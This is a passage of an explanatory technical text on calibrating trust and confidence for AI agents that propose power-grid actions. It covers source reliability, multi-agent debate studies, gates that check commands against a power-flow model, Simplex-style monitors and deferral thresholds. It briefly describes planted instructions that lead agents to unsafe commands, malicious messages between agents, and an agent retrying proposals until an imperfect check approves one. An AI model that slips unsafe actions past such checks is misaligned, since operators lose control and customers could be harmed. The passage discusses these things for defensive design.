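*Subjective logic* expresses the same record as three numbers that add up to 1. With the usual prior weight of 2, they are

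belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

| Record | Mean reliability | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 agreements, 2 disagreements | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 4 agreements, 0 disagreements | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

The mean equals the belief plus half of the uncertainty. The half is a base rate, the reliability that engineers assume before they have any evidence. If sensors of the same make are right 99% of the time, engineers could use 0.99 instead, which would raise the new sensor's estimate from 0.833 to 0.997. Its uncertainty would stay at 0.333, so the record would still show that most of the estimate's support comes from other sensors.

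A sensor can have a mean reliability of 0.5 after no comparisons or after 50 agreements and 50 disagreements. The uncertainty is 1 in the first case and about 0.02 in the second. An agent could reduce the uncertainty in the first case by making a few comparisons, but more comparisons would not make the second sensor more reliable.

The check can also be wrong. If the source and the check err independently and never agree when either is wrong, the agreement rate is the product of their reliabilities. So if the check is right 98% of the time and agrees with the source 94.2% of the time, the source is right about 96% of the time.

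### Forgetting old evidence

A long record makes the estimate slow to respond when a sensor fails. After 100 agreements followed by 5 disagreements, the mean is still 101/107, or 0.94. Engineers can make old evidence count for less by multiplying both totals by a factor λ before adding each new result:

*r* ← λ*r* + (1 if the values agree, otherwise 0)

*s* ← λ*s* + (1 if they disagree, otherwise 0)

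With λ = 0.9, the 100 agreements count as only 10, and the mean before the failure is 0.917. Five disagreements then reduce it to 0.575. But the evidence can never count for more than 10 comparisons, so the uncertainty never falls below 0.167. A λ of 0.99 would raise that limit to 100 comparisons but would respond more slowly. For an outage schedule, engineers could apply the factor every hour rather than at every comparison, so that trust in the schedule also declines when nobody updates or checks it.

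Forgetting old observations does not protect against a source that is reliable until a critical moment. A meter under an attacker's control may agree with its check 1,000 times, which gives it a mean of 0.999, and then report a false value in the next emergency. The 1,000 agreements are not evidence against an attack, because a patient attacker would produce the same record as a working meter.

Keeping separate records for different conditions solves part of the problem. A current sensor may be accurate at normal loads and inaccurate at very high currents. If it has 1,000 agreements in normal operation but only 4 during overloads, the agent should judge its overload readings by the overload record, which has an uncertainty of 0.333. Separate records would reveal a sensor that fails under stress, but an attacker could also wait through several overloads.

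### Using trust in a decision

An agent can use Bayes' rule to discount a reading. Let π be the probability of an overload before the reading arrives, and suppose a source of reliability *R* reports one. If false alarms and missed overloads are equally likely, the new probability is

π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)(1 − *R*))

If other evidence makes an overload unlikely, with π = 0.10, an overload report raises the probability to 0.64 when it comes from the well-tested sensor, but only to 0.36 when it comes from the new one. If a second, independent source with a reliability of 0.942 also reports an overload, the probability rises from 0.36 to 0.90. If it reports a normal load instead, the probability falls to about 0.03. Asking a second source is therefore worth one of the ten available minutes when its answer could change the action.

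Subjective logic discounts a report by multiplying it by the belief in its source and moving the remainder to uncertainty. A definite report of an overload from the well-tested sensor becomes a belief of 0.923 and an uncertainty of 0.077, while the same report from the new sensor becomes 0.667 and 0.333. A control room could require a second source whenever the uncertainty exceeds, say, 0.20 and the proposed action would disconnect customers. Distrust in the source doesn't count as evidence for the opposite claim, which makes sense for a broken sensor whose readings are unrelated to the load.

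The agent also needs to know where each claim came from. Suppose its record contains a sensor reading of 112% and a power-flow result that confirms the overload. If the power-flow program used that reading as an input, the result isn't independent evidence. Engineers can prevent this double counting by labeling every claim with its original sensor, time and reliability, and passing these labels on to every result calculated from it. Zhang and colleagues recommend an existing standard, Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling, which links each statement to whoever holds it, the evidence for it and the cause of any doubt.

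Experiments with debating models show why it is safer to have a program discount less reliable sources than to put reliability values in the prompt and rely on the model to use them.

### Attaching confidence to messages

In *DebUnc*, Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) had three copies of a small model debate questions for three rounds and then vote. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics and arithmetic. After each round, a program estimated each copy's uncertainty from its token probabilities and shared the estimates with the others. One version printed a confidence from 1 to 10 beside each answer. Another changed the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

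The attention method divides the weights of each copy's tokens by that copy's uncertainty, then rescales them to keep their combined total the same. For example, if two answers each have a total weight of 0.3 and the first has half the uncertainty of the second, their weights become 0.4 and 0.2. The method requires access to the model's code, so it doesn't work with closed models.

With Mistral-7B, average accuracy was 53% in an ordinary debate, 54% with printed confidence and 55% when the attention method applied to all answers. The gains were small because the uncertainty estimates were poor, with an average AUROC of about 0.63. Yoffe and colleagues also tested perfect estimates, based on the correct answers. Accuracy then rose to 67% with the attention method but only 57% with printed confidence. The model made little use of the printed numbers, even though every wrong answer was marked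 1 and every right answer 10. Newer models may use them better, but a utility would have to test that.

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, used confidence to weight votes. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, all models from 2023, answered a question, explained their reasoning and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. They then read one another's answers for up to three rounds. The team's answer was the one with the highest total weight:

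team answer = the answer *a* with the largest Σ *f*(*p*ᵢ), summed over the models that chose *a*

The function *f* spreads out the stated confidences *p*ᵢ, which tend to be uniformly high. It leaves 1.0 unchanged and turns values from 0.9 up to 1.0 into 0.8, values from 0.8 up to 0.9 into 0.5, values between 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.3, and anything lower into 0.1. Suppose two agents recommend option B with confidences of 0.85 and 0.75, and a third recommends A with 1.0. B wins a majority vote, and also wins by 1.60 to 1.00 if the confidences are used directly as weights. After the conversion, B's weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so A wins by 1.0 to 0.8.

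The system answered 79.0% of 100 StrategyQA questions correctly. Accuracy was 77.7% without confidence estimates and 72.2% when three copies of ChatGPT replaced the three different models. Using different models therefore raised accuracy more than weighting their votes did. With only 100 questions, the difference of 1.3 percentage points is too small to show that the confidence estimates helped.

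These weights depend on a model's stated confidence, not its past accuracy, so a model that always gives a confidence of 1.0 always receives full weight. For independent sources with known reliabilities and two possible answers, the best weight for a source with reliability *R* is ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). This gives 2.20 to a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.85 to one that is right 70% of the time. One source at 90% should outvote two at 70%, but not three.

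### Trust records for other agents

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep a record of past accuracy for each agent in a team, with different scores for different kinds of question. The system describes every question by a list of numbers and remembers whether each agent answered it correctly. An agent's score on a new question is proportional to

Σ γ^(age) × (+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) × (similarity to the new question)²

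The sum runs over past questions, and γ reduces the influence of old ones, as λ does. An agent that often fails at searching documents can still keep a high score for mathematics. Unlike subjective logic, this score has no separate term for uncertainty, so it is zero both for an agent without a record and for one with as many successes as failures on similar questions.

The researchers tested the method with five central models that chose among the answers of other models. In one setting of a test where the reliable agent changed, the record raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-0.6B from 46% to 71%. On questions outside the training subjects, choosing an agent by its score alone, before any agent had answered, did better than both a majority vote and always using the best single agent.

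Accuracy rose as the system received feedback on more of its decisions. A control room could collect such feedback more easily for sensors than for agents. It could compare two current sensors every few seconds, although successive comparisons are not independent. Collecting 50 verdicts on a switching agent would take about a year if there were one overload a week.

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) judge each message when it arrives, without waiting for the outcome. They require a message to be factually accurate, logically consistent, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, each of which either met all six requirements or violated exactly one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect the violations from a model's attention to the message.

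The classifiers separated acceptable from unacceptable messages more clearly than GPT-4o did when asked to rate the same qualities. The system blocks messages that exceed a threshold for any violation and keeps a dated record for each sender, so engineers can isolate an agent with repeated violations.

He et al. set each threshold to maximise the share of bad messages blocked minus the share of good messages blocked. This choice ignores how rare bad messages are. If 100 of 10,000 messages are bad, a filter that blocks 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones will block 90 bad messages and 990 good ones. Losing this many valid alarms might make a control room less safe, so it would probably need to send suspicious messages for a second check rather than delete them.

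### False consensus

Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources can err separately. Suppose two independent sources are each right 90% of the time, and an overload is as likely as not. If both report one, its probability is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988

If the second source copies the first, the probability stays at 0.90. Many real sources fall between full copying and full independence. If the second copies the first half of the time and is otherwise independent, their agreement raises the probability to 0.94.

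Engineers can measure the dependence between two sources by recording how often both are wrong in the same case. In 1,000 comparisons, two independent sources with 90% reliability would both be wrong about 10 times. If one source copied the other in half of the cases, both would be wrong about 55 times. Each source would make about 100 errors either way, so separate error counts would not reveal the dependence.

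Copies of one language model are far from independent. Chen and colleagues measured how similar three agents' explanations of an answer were, on a scale where identical texts would score 1. Explanations from three copies of ChatGPT scored 0.91, close to the 0.94 for paraphrases of a single explanation, while those from three different models scored 0.87. In one example, every copy started with the same wrong answer and kept it throughout the debate.

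Debate among copies of the same model also did not help on StrategyQA. When three copies debated, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.7% for ChatGPT, from 69.3% to 65.3% for Bard, and from 73.7% to 71.3% for Claude 2. On school mathematics problems, by contrast, debate raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 73.7% to 83.0%. Copies may be able to correct one another's calculation errors even when they share mistaken beliefs.

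Discussion makes different models less independent too. By the third round, the three models in ReConcile agreed on every StrategyQA question, but only about 79% of their unanimous answers were correct. An agent that treated the final votes as three independent sources would be far too confident. An agent should instead record the votes before the discussion, when each model has seen only the question.

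Feng and colleagues maintain a table of which agents tend to succeed or fail together. After each question, they subtract the team's average result from each agent's result, then update the table. If every agent fails, all the differences are zero and the question adds nothing to the table. The table can therefore show that two of five agents share a weakness, but not that all five do. Errors shared by the whole team are the most dangerous kind because voting can't expose them either.

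### Uncertainty lost between components

An agent's uncertainty can inform later components only if it is passed on to them. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define confidence laundering as the process by which an uncertain decision becomes a tidy output that later components trust too much. They compare two agents that choose among three search queries. One gives its preferred query a probability of 0.95, while the other gives the same query 0.36 and the alternatives 0.34 and 0.30. Both pass on identical text, so any score a later component computes from that text will be the same for both agents.

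The researchers tested how well different kinds of message preserve information about a model's uncertainty. The small model Qwen-1.5B answered each HotpotQA question 20 times with the help of web search. A question counted as uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. A second program then had to predict whether the question was uncertain from what the model passed on.

| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
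|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

A description in words preserved more information than a single number did, and the activations preserved the most. AUROC is a better guide than accuracy here. About 79% of the questions were uncertain by one of the paper's definitions, so if the comparison used that definition, a program that always predicted "uncertain" would have been about 79% accurate.

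The experiment measured whether the second program could recover the first model's uncertainty, not whether the answers were correct. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that activations are hard to interpret and that using them requires compatible models with accessible internals. Agents from different suppliers would usually have to exchange numbers and words instead.

A useful message would also give the reason for the doubt, because the remedy depends on it. A forecasting agent could report that demand will probably fall by 40 megawatts, with a likely range of 10 to 60, and that one weather station has sent no data for an hour. The planning agent could then look for another weather source, whereas it would know only to be careful if it had received just a score of 0.7.

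The components also have to use terms in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 140, which a general triage agent may treat as an emergency although it is normal for a newborn. Similarly, a load of 112% could be a percentage of a line's continuous rating or of the higher rating that operators may use for a short time. A message that omits the type of rating can mislead the next agent even if both agents and the sensor are perfectly reliable.

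### Falsified measurements and messages

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how readily language models accept false messages. He et al. argue that agents treat everything they receive as part of the context and lack the scepticism people use. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents were more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents and outperformed them in several network layouts. Both claims can be true, because traditional agents are a much lower standard than careful people.

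*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* builds on *Byzantine fault tolerance*, the ability of a group to reach a sound joint decision even when some members send false or contradictory messages. In the classic problem, where members exchange unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* bad ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. The paper's method gives more weight to agents whose internal signals indicate confidence. This helps if bad agents are unsure, but an attacker may be able to manipulate those signals.

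The rule for group size assumes a limit on how many members can be bad at once. Four copies of one model can break that assumption by all misreading the same instruction, and so can four meters that send their data through one compromised gateway. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker controls the gateway and would show a false overload on all four meters, which are otherwise accurate. If the prior probability of an overload was 50%, four matching overload readings raise it to 98%. If the prior was 10%, they raise it only to 85%. Adding more meters behind the same gateway would not change either result.

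Filters that examine the wording of messages offer little protection against falsified measurements. A false report that "Line 2 is at 112% of its rating" can be as clear, relevant and consistent as a true one. The filter by He and colleagues improved resistance to malicious messages between agents, but its training examples came from mathematics, programming and general questions. Neither that work nor *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports a test with falsified grid or plant measurements. To detect a false reading of 112%, the agent would need evidence from another route, such as a meter with its own communication link or a crew at the substation.

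## Checking a proposed action against a physical model

An agent can write a correctly worded switching command that would overload another line. To guard against this, engineers have a solver calculate how each proposed command would affect the grid. A program with fixed rules, often called a *gate*, then uses the result to release or refuse the command, regardless of how confident the agent is.

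*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a two-stage gate for an agent's commands. The first stage accepts only a few types of command, such as changing a generator's output or opening a line, and checks that the equipment exists and the values are in range. The second runs a power-flow calculation on a model of the grid. The gate releases the command only if the network stays connected and all flows, generator outputs and disconnected loads stay within their limits. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so it can't bypass the gate.

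The gate checks the consequences of a command, so it can also stop harmful commands that result from planted instructions. In 500 simulated attacks on a 14-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point), a filter that searched for suspicious phrases let through 210 unsafe commands, while the gate let through none. A random program stood in for the language model and chose unsafe actions 84% of the time, so the experiment did not test any model's resistance to attack.

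### Option B, step by step

Suppose that in the overload case 800 MW must flow between two areas over two parallel lines, each with a rating of 500 MW. In a simplified "DC" power-flow calculation, the flow on a line is

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / *x*,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends and *x* is its reactance, which measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. Both lines have the same angle difference, so the power divides in inverse proportion to reactance. With reactances of 0.03 and 0.07, the lines carry 560 MW and 240 MW, or 112% and 48% of their ratings.

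Option B reconfigures the substation. Suppose this sends the overloaded line's power through an extra connecting line, which raises the reactance of that path from 0.03 to 0.045. The overloaded line then carries 800 × 0.07/0.115 = 487 MW, or 97% of its rating, and the parallel line carries 313 MW, or 63%. The simplified calculation ignores voltage, so engineers also need a full AC power flow. Suppose the AC calculation finds a lowest voltage of 0.97 times nominal.

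*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) gives limits that engineers could apply to these results. The system studies requests to connect new plants to a grid and is separate from the similarly named GridMind. In normal operation, it requires voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times nominal and line loadings of at most 100%. It marks loadings within 5% of the limit as borderline, so option B passes this stage with a warning.

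The next stage, called an N-1 test, removes each remaining component in turn and repeats the calculation. The limits are looser, at 0.90 to 1.10 for voltage and 110% for loading. If the new connecting line failed, all 800 MW would move to the parallel line and load it to 160%. The grid did not have this weakness before the reconfiguration. By default, Grid-Mind rejects changes that introduce new failures, so it would reject option B even though B relieves the overload.

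Option A would pass the same rule, because shifting 86 MW of generation from one area to the other brings the overloaded line just below 100% of its rating and adds no new weakness. But if either line then tripped, the other would carry 714 MW, or 143% of its rating. The default rule doesn't count this against the option because the grid already couldn't survive the loss of a line. Full N-1 security would require a shift of 250 MW. If generators can change their output by 20 MW per minute, that takes 12.5 minutes, and the control room has only ten. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance how much security the gate should require in an emergency.

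### Tests on power grids

GridMind, the Argonne National Laboratory prototype, combines a language model with solvers that find the cheapest safe generation plan and run N-1 tests. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, solved the planning problem for a 118-bus test grid in every run. But when researchers asked for the five most critical lines, GridMind returned the same lines and a maximum overload of 137% with five of the models, and a slightly different set and an overload of 165% with GPT-5 Mini. All six used the same kind of power-flow tool, so a trusted solver doesn't guarantee a consistent answer to an open-ended question.

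A sample log shows another limit of automatic checks. The solver reported convergence and the quality check rated it as good, although generation was 373.6 MW below demand. The agent's final report did mention the gap and suggested a reporting error or unserved demand as possible causes. GridMind does not report the probability that an answer is wrong. The tests used standard grid models with no connection to live equipment, and Argonne describes GridMind as a co-pilot that does not replace operators.

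In *A Human-in-the-Loop LLM–Assisted Multi-Agent Framework for Distribution Grid Reliability Planning*, Zhuang and Sadikovic used data from 100 real feeders, the lines that carry power from substations to customers. Agents proposed changes such as new switching devices, a simulator calculated their effect on outages, and engineers reviewed the results. The agents' plans agreed with expert plans 84% of the time, compared with 89% for scripted rules and 96% for the manual process. Only 92% of the solutions for placing devices satisfied all constraints.

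The paper, written by energy company employees, reports that their system was about 40% faster than the manual process, but the times given, 81 and 100 seconds, imply a saving of 19%. They repeated each experiment ten times to estimate the variation in the averages, but gave no confidence estimates for individual plans. All of the work was offline planning.

In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions and answers drawn from a textbook. In their demonstration, a script simulated a synthetic 40-bus grid for Hawaii and the model explained the output. Both the original and the fine-tuned model correctly found the power at one bus and reported that no voltage was outside its limits. Fine-tuning mainly improved the style of the explanations.

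The numerical evaluation compared the wording of the model's answers with reference answers and found a similarity score of 0.77. Similar wording is a poor measure of safety, because an answer of 276 MW could look very similar to the correct answer of 27.6 MW. The system ran offline and gave no estimate of its uncertainty.

Some agents revise their proposals until they pass. In the GridDebugAgent prototype by Rojas and colleagues, the agent changes a simulated network, reruns the power flow and tries again until no violations remain or it reaches 50 rounds. Repeated attempts can get an unsafe action past an imperfect check, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit it. If a check wrongly approves 3% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, it has a 26% chance of approving at least one of ten unsafe proposals. Engineers should therefore measure the error rate of the whole loop.

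### Water, process plants and nuclear plants

In *WaterAdmin* (2026), Wen, Tang and colleagues gave the language model a less direct role. GPT-4o forecast water demand from descriptions of local events, and a separate trained optimiser set the pumps and valves. In a simulated network with 97 nodes, pressure under the best version still exceeded the upper limit in 7.6% of cases and fell below the lower limit in 15.0%. Under conventional rules, the figures were 93.5% and 3.1%.

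These violations occurred because training only penalised the optimiser for breaking the limits, and nothing blocked a bad command afterwards. The experiment reported no uncertainty for individual forecasts or commands. The language model has an even narrower role in a prototype for Jordan's water network, where it writes reports on simulation results. Autonomous control was still under development, according to *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026).

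Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built agents that respond to faults in process plants. After a fault, one agent plans a way back to normal operation and another turns the plan into valve commands or new controller settings. A simulator tests these commands or settings, and a program checks the results against operating limits and interlocks, rules that block dangerous combinations of equipment states. The program passes or rejects the plan without giving a probability. If it rejects the plan, the agents receive the reasons and try again. If they find no valid plan within a set time, a separate safety system takes over. The tests used simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

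Nuclear researchers have proposed similar arrangements. *NuHF Claw* (2026), which covers support for operators following control-room procedures, argues that a language model's reasoning should be tied to deterministic engineering models. The small language model in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) controlled a reactor only in a simulator. The language model in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) receives live temperatures, pressures and flows from a physical test rig, and operators can ask it whether raising the power would be safe.

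The clearest report of live control is in *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review. According to the review, the Advanced Light Source, a research facility in California that uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays, has deployed a control system driven by a language model. An accelerator is a physical system, but its failures don't cut off a city's electricity or water.

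### Runtime assurance and the fallback controller

The grid can remain unsafe after a gate refuses a bad command. When Rafy's gate refuses a command, it takes no action on the grid and alerts a person or a certified controller. This is reasonable if the grid is stable, but in the overload case the line keeps heating while the agent tries again.

Some gates change the command instead. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) describes a simulated energy market in which the gate scales back all power injections by a common factor until voltages and line loadings are within limits. This works for quantities that can vary continuously, such as generator output, but not for a breaker, which is either open or closed. The agent's stated confidence was in the original command and may not apply to the reduced one.

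*Runtime assurance* adds a *fallback controller* that can take over from the main controller, which normally runs the system. In its best-known form, the *Simplex architecture*, the main controller is complex and unverified, but the fallback is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor switches to the fallback before the system leaves the *recoverable states*, those from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

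The monitor lets the agent continue only if every state the system could reach before the next check is recoverable. Suppose the fallback in the overload case shifts generation by 20 MW per minute, so it needs 4.3 minutes to shift the necessary 86 MW. If the monitor checks once a minute, it has to switch to the fallback at minute 5, which lets the fallback finish at minute 9.3. If it switched at minute 6, the fallback would finish at minute 10.3, after the ten-minute limit. The agent therefore has five minutes to find a better solution.

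The monitor also has to check how the agent's actions affect the fallback. For example, the agent might propose using the only spare generator to lower costs elsewhere. An ordinary power-flow check would approve this if all lines stayed within their limits, but a Simplex monitor would reject it because the fallback needs that generator to relieve the overloaded line. The monitor would also reject the first step of a switching sequence if the fallback couldn't recover from the resulting state.

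Runtime assurance depends on correct information about the system. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) points out that Simplex architectures assume the monitor observes the system's true state. If the monitor underestimates the overload, it may calculate that the fallback needs three minutes instead of 4.3 and switch too late.

### Errors that pass the check

A physical check removes commands that the equipment cannot carry out or that would break a limit in the model. The remaining errors are all in commands that satisfy the solver's constraints.

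| Remaining error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The operator wants a line switched off for a repair crew, but the agent keeps it in service | Asking the operator to confirm the goal |
| Wrong model of the plant | A line's real rating is lower than the recorded one | Trying part of the action and measuring the response |
| False input data | The reading of 112% is false | A meter with its own communication link |
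| Permitted but poor choice | The agent disconnects customers when a generator change would have been enough | Comparing the costs of several permitted options |

Rafy measured how often the gate approves unsafe actions when its model of the grid is wrong. The gate approved none when the same model also determined which actions counted as unsafe, but this shows only that the program followed its own rules. When the real line ratings were 5% lower than the recorded ones, it approved 10% of unsafe actions. When they were 20% lower, it approved 30%. With errors of up to 20% in the measured load, it approved only 5.6%, partly because errors at different buses cancelled out.

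Xia found similar problems on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid with solar panels. The gate checked whether letting some panels export more power would push voltages too high. With correct records, it approved 3% of unsafe requests. This rose to 24% when the records understated a line's impedance, and to 42% when they assigned a panel to the wrong phase. Falsified measurements raised it to 95%. The requests were deliberately close to the voltage limit, so these rates would probably be lower in everyday operation.

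Xia's remedy was to check voltages with independent meters and then apply a quarter or half of the requested change as a trial. If the voltages did not respond as predicted, the gate blocked the rest of the change. This reduced the share of unsafe requests approved from 42% to 12% when the recorded phases were wrong, and from 24% to 10% when the recorded impedances were wrong. But the gate also rejected 22% of safe requests when the records were correct, up from 3%.

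A control room could test option A in the same way. If the agent shifts 20 MW of generation, the flow on the overloaded line should fall by 70% of that, or 14 MW. If it falls by only 8 MW, the model is wrong and the agent should stop. Option B doesn't allow a partial trial, because the breakers are either open or closed.

Xia also tested whether language models need to be forced to use a check. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could call the improved gate as a tool. When its use was voluntary, Haiku called it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. In 164 unsafe cases, Haiku caused 10 violations with the voluntary check and 12 with the compulsory one, while Sonnet caused 11 with the voluntary check and 14 with the compulsory one. These differences are small enough to be chance.

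Nearly all of these violations came from actions that the check had wrongly approved. Compulsory checking did prevent all 72 violations by a simple script that never called the tool, but it also blocked all of the script's safe actions, because the script never obtained an approval. Engineers still need to enforce the check, since they can't assume every future model will use it as often as these two did.

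### Confidence after the check

A physical check changes what the agent's confidence needs to cover. Take the earlier proposal to reconfigure a substation, which had a probability of 0.85 of being safe and 0.60 of being best. Suppose the gate approves 97% of safe actions and 3% of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved proposal is safe is

(0.85 × 0.97) / (0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.03) = 0.995

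Approval raises the probability that the proposed action is the best option only from 0.60 to 0.70. The check removes most of the doubt about safety but leaves a 30% chance that another option would do less harm. If the gate instead approved 42% of unsafe actions, as in the wrong-phase tests, an approved action would have only a 0.93 probability of being safe.

This calculation assumes that the gate is equally likely to approve any unsafe action, regardless of the agent's confidence. That may be false, because an outdated record can mislead both the agent and the gate. Engineers should therefore recalibrate the agent's confidence using only past proposals that passed the check. They also need separate confidence values for different errors. If the agent is unlikely to have understood the goal, it should ask the operator, but if option A is unlikely to be better than B, another study is needed.

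### Running many scenarios

A single power-flow calculation uses one value for each input, although demand, wind and line ratings are all uncertain. Engineers can include this uncertainty by drawing many sets of plausible inputs and running the calculation for each one. The estimated probability that an action is safe is

P(safe) ≈ (number of scenarios within all limits) / (number of scenarios)

Option B brought the overloaded line down to 97% of its rating when the transfer between the two areas was 800 MW. The line reaches 100% at 821 MW. If the real transfer varies around 800 MW with a standard deviation of 24 MW, the line is overloaded in about 19% of scenarios. A single calculation at 800 MW would not show this risk. With the same spread, shifting 150 MW of generation under option A would reduce the risk to 0.4% and take 7.5 minutes.

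With 1,000 scenarios, the 81% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Rafy's simplified check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, so 1,000 runs on a similarly small grid would take about 0.2 seconds. In GridMind's sample log, finding the cheapest generation plan for 118 buses took 3.4 seconds. Running that calculation 1,000 times in sequence would take almost an hour, so a control room would need many processors or fewer scenarios.

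Scenarios account only for errors in the inputs that engineers vary. If every run uses the same wrong line rating, even 1,000 successful runs will not reveal the error. Engineers should also vary ratings, impedances and breaker positions, using past errors in the records as a guide. They should vary related inputs together. A heatwave can raise demand and lower line ratings at the same time, so drawing these inputs independently would make the worst cases look too rare.

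Ren, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Balance Energy Systems?*, used GPT-4 to set the probabilities of wind-power scenarios. Their solver scheduled three conventional generators for a simulated day, with five possible levels of wind power at each branching point. The standard method gave the middle level a probability of 40% and each extreme about 5.6%. GPT-4 revised these probabilities using past forecast errors, and the solver then minimised the expected cost.

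In ten trials, the daily cost averaged $185.6 million, compared with $187.7 million for the standard method, though one trial cost more than the standard method. Unserved demand fell from 3.04 to 2.24 gigawatt-hours. The trials differed because GPT-4's answers varied, so their spread does not show how the method would perform in different weather.

The solver sometimes cut off customers while also discarding available wind power, because no constraint ruled out this combination. A gate with the same constraints would have approved these poor schedules. The experiment was a simulation that measured costs. It did not test whether the wind reached each level as often as GPT-4's probabilities implied.

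## Deciding whether the agent acts, asks or hands over

A proposal that passes the physical check can still be the wrong choice, so the control room needs a rule for choosing a response based on the agent's remaining uncertainty. The agent can carry out the action, ask the operator, or hand the decision over to the operator or the fallback controller. A conformal planner asks whenever its prediction set contains more than one option, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. On a power grid, the rule has to take those consequences into account.

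### Classes of action

Engineers can sort actions by how much harm a mistake does, whether operators can undo it, and how much time there is to decide. The table does this for the overload case. The losses are in invented units, and the starting times assume that switching the substation takes two minutes and disconnecting customers takes one.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Can operators undo it? | Latest start |
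|---|---|---|---|
| Run another study | 5 | Nothing to undo, but the time is gone | None |
| A: change generator output | 20 | Usually, at some cost | Minute 5.7 |
| B: reconfigure the substation | 100 | Yes, unless another line has tripped | Minute 8 |
| C: disconnect customers | 1,000 | They can restore power, but not the lost hours | Minute 9 |

At a confidence of 0.95, one proposal in 20 is wrong, so the average loss is 1 unit for a generator change and 50 for a disconnection. A threshold that suits generator changes would let the agent carry out disconnections that are far too risky, while one strict enough for disconnections would make it ask about almost every generator change.

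An agent that is too cautious about a mild action can be forced to take a drastic one. Changing generator output is the easiest option to undo, but it is also the first to become unavailable, because generators respond slowly. Without a fallback controller, an agent that spent six minutes on studies could then only switch the substation or cut off customers.

### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the proposed action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of a question. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. If the operator always knows the answer, asking costs only *c*. The agent should act when

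(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and a question a loss of 4, the agent should act only when the probability that its action is correct is above 0.96. This is Chow's rule, published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to classify a case. The threshold depends only on the losses, so it is the same for weaker and stronger models, but a weaker model should exceed it less often.

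The costs are easy to get wrong. Bachar and colleagues set a threshold for content moderation from the reviewers' pay and the revenue lost through undetected errors. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so under Chow's rule the model's decision should stand when its confidence is above 0.36. But their formula adds a cost for every error that gets through and subtracts one for every error a reviewer catches. This counts errors twice, which raises the theoretical threshold to 0.68. The best threshold on their validation data was near 0.5. A utility that made the same mistake would ask its operators too many questions.

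### Learning to defer

Operators also make mistakes, and their answers take time. *Learning to defer* extends Chow's rule by comparing the agent's expected loss with the operator's. If the operator errs with probability *e* and waiting adds an expected loss of *w*, asking costs *c* + *eL* + *w*. The agent should then act when

*p* > 1 − *e* − (*c* + *w*)/*L*

| Situation | Expected loss from asking | Agent acts above |
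|---|---|---|
| Wrong action costs 100, operator never errs | 4 | 0.96 |
| Operator errs 2% of the time | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.94 |
| Waiting also has an expected loss of 5 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 | 0.89 |
| Wrong action costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 4 + 20 + 5 = 29 | 0.971 |

The operator's 2% error rate and the harm caused by waiting both lower the confidence the agent needs before acting. Even an enormous loss would not raise the threshold above 0.98, because beyond that point the agent is right more often than the operator.

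With the same operator and the same loss from waiting, the threshold for a generator change is 0.53. The agent should never ask whether to run a study, since asking loses more than a wasted study would. If the control room used a threshold of 0.971 for every action, an agent with a confidence of 0.90 would ask about a generator change and lose 9.4 units, although acting would lose 2 on average. If it used 0.89 for every action, the agent would disconnect customers at the same confidence, with an expected loss of 100 instead of 29.

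These thresholds fail if the confidence values are wrong. In the earlier example, 400 proposals had a mean confidence of 0.95, but only 85% were correct. With a threshold of 0.94 and a loss of 100 units per error, the agent would act on a typical proposal in that group. The average loss from acting would be 15 units, compared with 6 for asking.

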